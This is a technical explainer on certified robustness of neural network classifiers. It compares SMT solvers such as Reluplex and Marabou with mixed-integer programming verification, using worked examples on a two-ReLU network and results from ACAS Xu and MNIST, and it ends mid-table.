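# Certified robustness of neural networks: SMT solving, mixed-integer programming and randomized smoothing compared

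## What does a certificate prove, and what does an attack prove?

Researchers in certified robustness try to prove that, for a given neural network and input, no small change to the input can alter the network's answer. Such a proof is called a certificate. An attack is a search for a small change that does alter the answer. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, and much of it uses small images, especially the 28-by-28-pixel greyscale handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset.

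A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values in a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network computes a score for every label, layer by layer, and returns the label with the highest score. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants and (except in the last layer) applies an activation function to each result. The usual choice in this field is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, a network of ReLUs divides its input space into regions and is a linear function inside each one. The exact verification methods all rely on this property.

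### Small changes, and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel in its valid range. Their search was only approximate, but for every network and sample they tried, it found a misclassified image that looked almost the same as the original. In their MNIST tests, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51% even though it made the digits hardly readable. A network can therefore pass any number of noise tests and still have an adversarial example near every input.

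In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain adversarial examples using a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average magnitude w. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the output moves by ε·w·n. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the output grows with the number of inputs. Their fast gradient sign attack applies this to a whole network by computing the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moving each pixel by ε according to the gradient's sign. This step is the worst possible change for logistic regression, which is a linear model, but only an educated guess at it for a network with ReLUs.

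A robustness proof must define the perturbation set, which is the collection of changed inputs that the attacker may use. This set usually contains every point within distance ε of the original in some norm. The l-infinity norm measures a change by its largest effect on any one coordinate. Goodfellow and colleagues motivated it by the way computers store images. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that. The l2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. In two dimensions the l-infinity set is a square and the l2 set is a disc, which are similar, but in many dimensions the two norms can give very different sizes for the same change. A change of 0.1 to all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has l-infinity size 0.1 and l2 size 2.8. Certified radii are therefore not directly comparable across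 norms, and solver-based methods mostly certify l-infinity sets while randomized smoothing mostly certifies l2 sets.

The robust radius of an input is its distance to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call it the maximal safe radius in *When to Trust AI*, and others call it the minimum adversarial distortion. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every change in the perturbation set.

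*SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), puts all this as one problem, which is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If the smallest margin is positive, the input is robust. An attack tries to find one point where the margin is zero or less, while a certificate has to show that no such point exists among infinitely many candidates.

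### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLUs and the margin

m(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2).

The network returns label A when m is positive and label B otherwise. (Its two ReLUs are the same as in the first layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's worked example.) The input under test is the origin, where m = 2.5 and the label is A. The attacker can move each coordinate by at most ε. Each ReLU is either active (its input is positive) or inactive, so there are four cases.

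| Active ReLUs | Margin in this case | Smallest value when \|x1\| and \|x2\| are at most ε |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 2.5 − 2ε |
| Only the first | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 2.5 − 2ε |
| Only the second | 2.5 − x1 + x2 | 2.5 − 2ε |
| Neither | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The margin is at least 2.5 − 2ε, which is positive when ε is less than 1.25. At ε = 1.25 the attacker can reach the point (1.25, 0), where both ReLUs output 1.25, the margin is zero and the label becomes B. So the robust radius is 1.25. The argument needs both the table, which shows that no closer point changes the label, and the point (1.25, 0), which rules out a larger radius. The l2 radius is also 1.25 here, because the Euclidean length of a change is never less than its l-infinity size and (1.25, 0) lies at Euclidean distance 1.25.

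Now suppose that a weaker attack moves only x2. With x1 at zero, one ReLU outputs |x2| and the other outputs zero, so m = 2.5 − |x2| and the attack first succeeds at 2.5. This adversarial example proves that the robust radius is at most 2.5. The true radius is half that, so reporting "no successful attack below 2.5" as a measure of robustness would overstate it by a factor of two. The fast gradient sign attack does even worse. At the origin, both ReLUs have an input of zero, where common software sets the slope to zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack does not move for any ε.

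Certificates can be too weak in the same way. For example, a quick proof could use the fact that x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are each at most 2ε, so the two ReLUs together output at most 4ε and the margin is at least 2.5 − 4ε. This proof is valid, but it guarantees robustness only for ε below 0.625, half the true radius. The bound is loose because it allows both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 to reach 2ε at once, which would require x2 to be both ε and −ε.

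### Bounds from below and from above

In general, as in the hand calculation, a certified radius is a lower bound on the robust radius, and the distance to any adversarial example is an upper bound. Szegedy and colleagues made the point about lower bounds in 2013, when they estimated how strongly each layer can amplify a change. They noted that small estimates rule out adversarial examples, but large ones do not show that any exist.

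*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) measured how far a strong attack overshoots the true minimum distance to an adversarial example, using an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The test covered ten images with nine wrong labels each, or 90 cases. For each case, the researchers started with a range from zero to the distance the attack found. They repeatedly used a verifier to check whether an adversarial example existed within some intermediate distance, narrowing the range each time until it was less than 0.001 wide. In the l-infinity norm, the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases. In those 38, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038, so the attack was close to optimal on average. In many individual cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's distance, because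 gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The attack's distance averaged 0.063 over all 90 cases, so the 38 are not a random sample; the verifier tended to finish where an adversarial example was close by.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Accuracy under attack is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. Robust accuracy lies between the two. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, and accuracy under attack depends on the attack as well as the network. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which running a second, less computationally demanding verifier before the first raised the certified share from 22% to 36%, while the network and the 48% upper bound on its robust accuracy stayed the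 same. Dependence on the attack is more troubling, because many defences that withstood the attacks of their day failed against later ones.

Terminology varies between papers. Maleki and Adibi call the certified share "empirical robust accuracy", although "empirical" elsewhere usually refers to results under attack. Other papers report adversarial error, the share of inputs that are not robust, so an attack gives the lower bound and a certificate gives the upper bound, the reverse of the bounds on robust accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) reports adversarial error. For one of its MNIST classifiers, at an l-infinity radius of 0.1, it lists the result of projected gradient descent (PGD, an attack that takes many small gradient steps and stays inside the perturbation set), the best earlier certificate and its own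 exact result.

| Method | Adversarial error | The same result as accuracy | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 4.11% | 95.89% | Error from below, accuracy from above |
| Exact verification | 4.38% | 95.62% | Nothing left open |
| Best earlier certificate | 5.82% | 94.18% | Error from above, accuracy from below |

Of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set, PGD missed adversarial examples for 27, and the earlier certificate failed to certify 144 that were robust. Before the exact calculation, nobody could tell which of these 171 images were robust.

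### What kind of guarantee

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with a proof or a counterexample. The quick proof above is sound but incomplete: at ε = 1 it shows only that the margin is at least −1.5, which leaves robustness undecided, while the four-case table gives 0.5 and certifies the input. An incomplete verifier's failure to certify an input is therefore no evidence that an adversarial example exists. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, because it leaves some queries open. Soundness is also limited in practice, because its definition assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers.

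Li and colleagues note that an attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would be a complete verifier, because its failure to find one would prove that none exists. No gradient-based attack is guaranteed to do this.

Guarantees also differ in whether they involve chance. A deterministic verifier never certifies an input that is not robust. A probabilistic verifier may do so with a probability of at most α, which the user fixes in advance, for instance at 0.1%. This chance of error comes from the verifier's own random sampling. A correct certificate covers every point in the perturbation set, so an α of 0.1% does not mean that 99.9% of perturbations are harmless. With α at 0.1%, a test set of 10,000 inputs could produce as many as ten false certificates on average.

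Each certificate covers one input. In the example network, the point (1, 0) also has label A, but its margin is only 0.5 and its robust radius is 0.25. At ε = 0.5 the origin is robust but this point is not, so a proof for the origin does not establish robustness at (1, 0). Certified accuracy summarises these proofs over a test set and estimates how often a new input would be both correctly classified and certifiable, but certifying a particular new input requires running the verifier again.

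*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so a network can be confidently wrong at an input and still have a valid certificate there. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because test inputs come with known labels. The paper also distinguishes being robust from being certifiable. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A large network may resist every known attack even though there is no workable way to prove that it is robust.

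### The methods in outline

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver encodes the network and the claim "some allowed change alters the label" as logical and arithmetic conditions, then either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) writes the same network as linear constraints, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain, and searches for the smallest margin. Branch-and-bound verifiers compute fast, loose bounds on the margin and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that returns the original's most probable answer under random noise. It derives a certified radius, with a small chance of error, from how far that answer's probability exceeds the others'.

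## How does an SMT solver prove a network robust?

To prove a network robust, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver has to show that no counterexample exists. The user gives it a query containing the network's equations, the limits on the input and the requirement that the label change. The solver returns either "satisfiable", along with an adversarial example, or "unsatisfiable", meaning the network is robust for every input within those limits.

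For the example network, let b1 = x1 + x2 and b2 = x1 − x2 be the inputs of the two ReLUs, and let f1 and f2 be their outputs. The margin is 2.5 − f1 − f2, so the label changes when f1 + f2 is at least 2.5. At ε = 1 the query is

b1 = x1 + x2, b2 = x1 − x2, f1 = ReLU(b1), f2 = ReLU(b2), |x1| ≤ 1, |x2| ≤ 1, f1 + f2 ≥ 2.5.

All the constraints are linear except the two ReLU conditions, and those become linear once each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. This leaves the same four cases as in the hand calculation, each solvable with ordinary linear arithmetic.

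| Active ReLUs | f1 + f2 ≥ 2.5 becomes | Why this is impossible at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x1 ≥ 2.5 | x1 is at most 1 |
| Only the first | x1 + x2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 + x2 is at most 2 |
| Only the second | x1 − x2 ≥ 2.5 | x1 − x2 is at most 2 |
| Neither | 0 ≥ 2.5 | False for every input |

Every case contradicts the input bounds, so the query is unsatisfiable and the origin is robust at ε = 1. At ε = 1.3, the bounds allow x1 ≥ 1.25, which the first case requires. The solver can then return (1.25, 0), the adversarial example already found by hand. Each query tests a single ε, so finding the robust radius takes a series of queries, as in the search by Carlini and colleagues.

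If a classifier has more than two labels, the last condition needs an "or", because the network may assign any of the wrong labels to a counterexample. The field's annual competition uses this encoding, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

### Choices and arithmetic

An SMT solver combines a satisfiability (SAT) solver, which works on formulas made only of true/false variables, with a theory solver, which here reasons about linear arithmetic over real numbers. The standard SAT procedure, DPLL, dates from 1961 and is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It picks a variable, gives it a value and works out which other values that choice forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it goes back and changes an earlier choice. Combining DPLL with a theory solver gives DPLL(T), where T stands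 for the theory. For a network, "the first ReLU is active" can be a true/false variable. The SAT solver assigns values to these variables, and the theory solver checks whether the corresponding inequalities have a common solution.

A general SMT solver can handle a network if each ReLU is written as "if b ≥ 0 then f = b, else f = 0", but with n ReLUs it may have to check up to 2^n combinations of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this worst case also occurs in practice. It cites earlier work by Pulina and Tacchella, who passed piecewise linear approximations of networks to standard SMT solvers and could handle at most 20 hidden nodes.

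### Reluplex, step by step

Katz and colleagues moved the ReLUs into the theory solver. Their algorithm, Reluplex, gives each ReLU an input variable b and an output variable f, and lets their values temporarily violate f = max(0, b) during the search.

The method extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for every variable, along with a set of equations that each express one variable (called basic) in terms of the others. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones. To change a basic variable, it first pivots, rearranging an equation so that the variable swaps roles with a non-basic one. If a basic variable is out of bounds, and the bounds on the other variables in its equation prevent any change that would bring it closer to its allowed range, the conditions have no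 solution.

Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and first repairs any that are out of bounds. Once all variables are within bounds, it picks a ReLU whose b and f are inconsistent and changes one to match the other. If this pushes another variable out of bounds, the solver repairs that too. Here is one possible run on the example network at ε = 1.3.

| Step | x1 | x2 | b1 | f1 | b2 | f2 | What is still wrong |
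|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | f1 + f2 is below 2.5 |
| Raise f1 + f2 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | b1 and f1 disagree |
| Set b1 to match f1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | x1 is above 1.3; b2 and f2 disagree |
| Lower x1 to 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 | b2 and f2 disagree |
| Set f2 to match b2 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | b1 and f1 disagree |
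| Set b1 to match f1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | b2 and f2 disagree |

From here, the last two repairs keep undoing each other, changing the values by 0.1 each time. The equations keep b1 + b2 at 2·x1 = 2.6, while f1 + f2 stays at 2.5, so b1 = f1 and b2 = f2 cannot both hold.

Splitting breaks this kind of loop. The implementation counts the repairs and pivots made for each ReLU and splits on that ReLU when the count reaches five. It assumes one state, continues the search, and tries the other state if the first fails. A ReLU with an assumed state is a linear equation. With both ReLUs assumed active, simplex finds a solution with x1 between 1.25 and 1.3, such as (1.25, 0). The limit on repairs also guarantees that the search ends, provided the simplex steps follow a rule that prevents cycling. Often no split is needed. In Katz and colleagues' worked example, which also has two ReLUs,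 repairs alone reach a solution.

Reluplex also derives tighter bounds as it goes, and at ε = 1 these settle the example without a split. Both b1 and b2 are at most 2, so f1 and f2 are too. Since f1 + f2 has to reach 2.5, each must be at least 0.5, so both ReLUs are active. Then f1 + f2 equals 2·x1, which is at most 2 and so cannot reach 2.5. At ε = 1.3 the same reasoning shows only that f1 and f2 are at least −0.1, so both ReLUs remain unstable, meaning that each could still be active or inactive.

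When a variable's derived lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the current assumptions contradict each other. Conflict analysis traces the contradiction back to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused it, the solver can drop the sixth, seventh and eighth without trying their other states.

### The aircraft tests

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were a candidate replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 GB. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and only five inputs: the distance and angle to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

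The first test compared Reluplex with five other solvers on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a four-hour limit. Reluplex solved all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser given a mixed-integer encoding, solved three. The SMT solvers Yices and MathSat solved two each, and CVC4 and Z3 solved none. All eight queries were satisfiable, so the results show how well the tools find a solution but are little evidence of how well they prove that none exists.

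The main test used ten properties that the networks ought to have. Times are totals over all the networks that gave a result.

| Situation and required behaviour | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 109.6 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23.0 |
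| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50.1 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
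| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11.1 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 27.7 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a real fault, a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network.

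These proofs cover large regions of input space, which sampling cannot do. They were possible because the search stayed far from the worst case. The networks had 300 ReLUs, but the average maximum depth of nested splits ranged from 21 to 69 across the properties. Splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough for bound derivation to fix the rest. A single network could still take two days to verify.

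A smaller test covered robustness in this report's sense, with one network, five arbitrary inputs and five l-infinity radii from 0.01 to 0.1. At one input, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 and found an adversarial example at 0.05, so the robust radius lies between the two. Another input was robust at every radius tested, but the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01, 1,331 seconds at 0.05 and 14,560 seconds at 0.1, about 2,400 times as long as at 0.01. A larger perturbation set tends to leave more ReLUs unstable, and the solver may have to split on each one.

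Katz and colleagues also described a global version of robustness, which compares two copies of the network on any two nearby inputs. Checking it doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and they could do it only for small networks.

### Other early approaches

Ehlers published another dedicated solver, Planet, in the same year. According to *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023), Planet and Reluplex both handle the two states of a ReLU inside the theory solver and split only on demand, so the SAT solver does not have to process every combination from the start. Both are sound and complete in principle, but neither scaled to large networks.

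In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues replace the infinite set of changed inputs with a finite set of points, check that the label is the same at all of them, and carry the process through the network layer by layer. The method does not depend on a particular activation function. But as Katz and colleagues object, its proofs hold only if the finite points represent everything between them, whereas Reluplex covers the whole continuous set.

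Reluplex accepts only fully connected layers, but most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers. In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore ran Reluplex on only the final layers of an MNIST network. They stored the features that the earlier layers computed from an image of a 6 and let each feature change by up to δ. The label stayed the same at δ = 0.2 but changed to 5 at δ = 0.3. Because δ measures changes in features, the result at 0.2 does not certify robustness to any particular change in the pixels.

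### Marabou and checkable proofs

Marabou began as a reimplementation of Reluplex. Its second version, described in *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), uses DeepSoI by default instead of the Reluplex repair procedure. DeepSoI adds up how badly the current values violate all the ReLU conditions and searches for values that bring the total to zero. When splitting, Marabou gives priority to the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on this total. It also computes bounds layer by layer through the network at every new state of the search, which can fix some ReLUs as active or inactive without a split.

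Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of them and at least ten times as fast on 263, and median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB.

Marabou can also produce a proof for a separate program to check. A "satisfiable" answer can be checked by running the network on the counterexample. An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to check, because it covers every case the solver ruled out. Marabou records these cases as a tree with one branch for each state of a split ReLU, and at the end of each branch it stores a weight for each equation. The checker only has to multiply the equations by these weights, add them, and confirm that the variable bounds make the resulting equation impossible. In the example at ε = 1 with both ReLUs active, the equations are f1 = x1 + x2 and f2 = x1 − x2. With weights of 1 and 1, they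 add up to f1 + f2 = 2·x1, where the left side must be at least 2.5 and the right side is at most 2.

Marabou produced such proofs for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu benchmarks, and together these proofs had more than 1.46 million branch ends. The size of a proof depends on the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

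### Learning from contradictions

Modern SAT solvers owe much of their speed to conflict-driven clause learning. After a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a condition, called a conflict clause, that rules out that combination in the rest of the search. Duong and colleagues argue that Planet and Reluplex gave up most of this benefit by moving the ReLU cases into the theory solver. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, moves the cases back to the SAT solver, with one true/false variable per ReLU. Its theory solver combines linear programming with fast approximate bounds on the network's output.

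The example at ε = 1 shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the solver first assumes that the first ReLU is inactive. Then f1 is zero and f2 would have to reach 2.5, but f2 is at most 2. This contradiction does not involve the state of the second ReLU, so the solver learns the clause "the first ReLU is active", which rules out two of the four cases at once. With the first ReLU active, f1 is at most 2, so f2 must be at least 0.5 and the second ReLU must be active as well. The remaining case fails because x1 cannot reach 1.25. The solver needed only one guess to rule out all four cases. In a network with hundreds of ReLUs, a clause about a few of them can remove branches in many distant parts of the search.

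NeuralSAT also restarts when a search takes too long, for example after 300 steps or 50 seconds. It discards its current choices but keeps the learned clauses, which hold in any order it tries next. On one difficult benchmark, clause learning and restarts together raised the number of problems it solved by 53%. Duong and colleagues also report that NeuralSAT clearly outperformed Marabou, but the two tools differ in more than clause learning, so the 53% is better evidence for the technique. A follow-up, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), adds a search for ReLUs that earlier choices have forced into one state. NeuralSAT placed second in the 2025 competition (Kaulen and colleagues) and fourth in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

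A solver can also reuse learned clauses in a later query. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), the later query must concern the same network and allow no inputs or outputs that the earlier one excluded. In the example, "the first ReLU is active" is a valid clause at ε = 1 and therefore at any smaller ε. The clause is not valid at ε = 1.3, because the point (1.25, −1.3) changes the label with the first ReLU inactive. A search for the robust radius can therefore reuse clauses when it decreases ε, but not when it increases it.

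Wu and colleagues were still adding clause learning to Marabou in early 2024. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) has since connected Marabou to CaDiCaL, an established SAT solver, and derives the clauses from Marabou's proofs. When a branch fails, PICID works backwards through the proof to find the assumptions it used and puts only those in the clause. In the example, the proof for an inactive first ReLU uses f1 = 0 and the upper bound on f2, so the clause leaves out the second ReLU's state. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) had proposed learning clauses with its method for removing unneeded steps from Marabou's proofs.

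PICID writes its proofs in a standard format that an independent checker can read, and more than 99% of them passed. It returned one wrong answer in the evaluation, and the proof record showed which steps could have caused it. The proofs do not yet cover the simplifications that Marabou makes before the search, and PICID currently accepts only ReLU networks.

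## How does mixed-integer programming find the exact answer?

A mixed-integer program (MIP) minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints, where some variables must be whole numbers. To verify a network, the user minimises the margin. An SMT solver gives a yes-or-no result for one ε at a time, whereas a MIP solver returns the smallest margin. A MIP solver can also find the robust radius in one run, by minimising the distance from the original input while requiring the label to change. Tjeng and colleagues formulated this second problem for several norms. The problem stays linear for the l-infinity norm, but the l2 norm makes the objective quadratic, which requires a different type of solver.

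### Encoding a ReLU

Take a ReLU with input b and output f, and suppose that b stays between l and u throughout the perturbation set. If l is at least zero, the ReLU is always active and f = b. If u is at most zero, it is always inactive and f = 0. Neither case needs a whole-number variable. An unstable ReLU, with l below zero and u above it, gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

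f ≤ b − l(1 − a), f ≥ b, f ≤ u·a, f ≥ 0.

Each value of a recovers one side of the ReLU.

| Constraint | With a = 0 (inactive) | With a = 1 (active) |
|---|---|---|
| f ≤ b − l(1 − a) | f ≤ b − l | f ≤ b |
| f ≥ b | f ≥ b | f ≥ b |
| f ≤ u·a | f ≤ 0 | f ≤ u |
| f ≥ 0 | f ≥ 0 | f ≥ 0 |
| All four together | f = 0, with b between l and 0 | f = b, with b between 0 and u |

This is a "big-M" encoding, named after the large constant M that traditionally switches off a constraint when it should not apply. Here −l and u take the place of M. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the constraints match the ReLU exactly, provided l and u are valid. If u were too small, the constraints would exclude outputs that the network can produce, and the solver might certify an input that is not robust. Bounds that are wider than necessary are still valid,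 but they slow the search.

### Allowing fractions

A MIP solver begins by dropping the whole-number requirement, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. Now a can be anything between 0 and 1. As a increases, the limit u·a rises and the limit b − l(1 − a) falls, so f can be largest where the two meet, at a = (b − l)/(u − l). The constraint on f becomes

f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l),

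which is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with f ≥ 0 and f ≥ b, it encloses a triangle whose two lower sides are the ReLU itself. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, give a direct proof of this equivalence, and Tjeng and colleagues note that Ehlers had used the same triangle.

In the example network at ε = 1, both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so a ReLU with input b outputs at most (b + 2)/2. Adding the two limits gives f1 + f2 ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The smallest relaxed margin is therefore −0.5, which doesn't settle whether the network is robust. The relaxation reaches this margin, for example, at the input (1, 0) with both a's at 0.75 and both outputs at 1.5. At that input, each ReLU in the real network outputs 1, and the margin is 0.5.

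To close this gap, the solver fixes one fractional variable at 0 and then at 1, and solves a linear program for each.

| Branch | Smallest relaxed margin | An input where it occurs | Real margin at that input |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ReLU fixed | −0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| First inactive | 0.5 | (1, −1) | 0.5 |
| First active | −0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
| First active, second inactive | 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0.5 |
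| Both active | 0.5 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

When the first ReLU is inactive, the lower bound on the margin is already 0.5, and the solver does not need to split on the second ReLU. When the first ReLU is active, the solver must split on the second, and both resulting branches give 0.5. No branch allows a margin below 0.5, and real inputs reach that value, so it is the true minimum.

This procedure is called branch and bound. The relaxations give a lower bound on the smallest margin, any real input gives an upper bound, and the search ends when the two are equal. A user who only wants a certificate can stop earlier, once the lower bound in every remaining branch is positive. For other values of ε, the relaxation without any splits gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 3ε, which certifies the origin for ε below 0.833. The quick proof in the first section certifies it for ε below 0.625, and the robust radius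 is 1.25.

### Computing the bounds

Several groups had already used MIP to verify networks when Tjeng and colleagues published their verifier in 2017. Much of its advantage came from how it computes the bounds l and u. The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of each neuron's input from the ranges in the previous layer and ignores any connection between them. A tighter method uses linear programming to minimise and maximise each neuron's input over a linear relaxation of the preceding layers. This requires solving two linear programs per neuron, which scales badly to deep and large networks, according to *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026).

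Tjeng and colleagues' method, progressive bounds tightening, runs interval arithmetic first and then uses linear programs only for ReLUs whose state is still uncertain, because a tighter bound would not improve the encoding of a ReLU already known to be stable. The first layer never needs linear programs because the inputs vary independently, which makes interval arithmetic exact there.

To measure what each part of the verifier contributed, they removed one part at a time and verified an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. These are average times per image.

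| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Search (s) | Images that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete verifier | 3.44 | 0.08 | None |
| Linear programs from the start | 7.66 | 0.11 | None |
| Bounds computed for all valid images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 0.47% |
| One constant M in place of l and u | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 3.00% |

The complete verifier spent nearly all of its time computing bounds, then finished more than 95% of the images without branching. In the third version, the bounds had to hold for every possible image, not only those in the perturbation set. They could therefore be computed once, in 3,593 seconds that the table leaves out, and reused for each image. But they were so wide that the search took about 700 times as long.

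Like some earlier verifiers, the last version replaces l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u. For a ReLU whose input runs from −0.1 to 5, this raises the top of the triangle at b = 0 from about 0.1 to 2.5. With this change, both stages became more than a thousand times slower.

Tjeng and colleagues also computed exact robust radii for small MNIST networks and were two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex in the l-infinity norm. They took Reluplex's times from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it, so hardware differences may explain part of the gap. On the same networks, the largest radius that any of the incomplete verifiers could certify was on average less than half the true radius.

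### Exact error rates

This speed allowed Tjeng and colleagues to be the first to measure the exact adversarial error of an MNIST classifier, the 4.38% at ε = 0.1 quoted in the first section. They repeated the measurement on networks with the same architecture, each trained for a larger radius.

| ε | Error without any attack | PGD attack | Exact adversarial error | Best earlier certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
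| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD missed 976 vulnerable images out of 10,000, compared with 27 at ε = 0.1. The attack almost always succeeded when an adversarial example lay close to the original image, but its success rate dropped sharply when the nearest one was just inside the permitted distance. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network whose nearest adversarial examples lie just within ε, which would make it falsely appear robust under PGD.

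The largest network they tested had 107,496 ReLUs, several orders of magnitude more than any complete verifier had handled before. It classified CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, they placed its adversarial error between 77.29% and 77.60%, with 0.31% of the images unresolved after 20 minutes each. But the network was a poor classifier. It got only 27.07% of the test images right before any attack, and the verifier certified 22.40% of all test images.

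### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

A stable ReLU adds nothing to the search, so the number of unstable ReLUs matters more than the total. The number of wrong labels that the verifier cannot rule out also matters, because each one needs another 0-or-1 variable. The verifier can rule out a label if its highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of another label. Tjeng and colleagues' averages per image show both effects, with ε = 0.1 for the MNIST networks and 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 network.

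| Network and training | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Labels ruled out | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, certified training | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15.23 |
| MNIST, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.33 |
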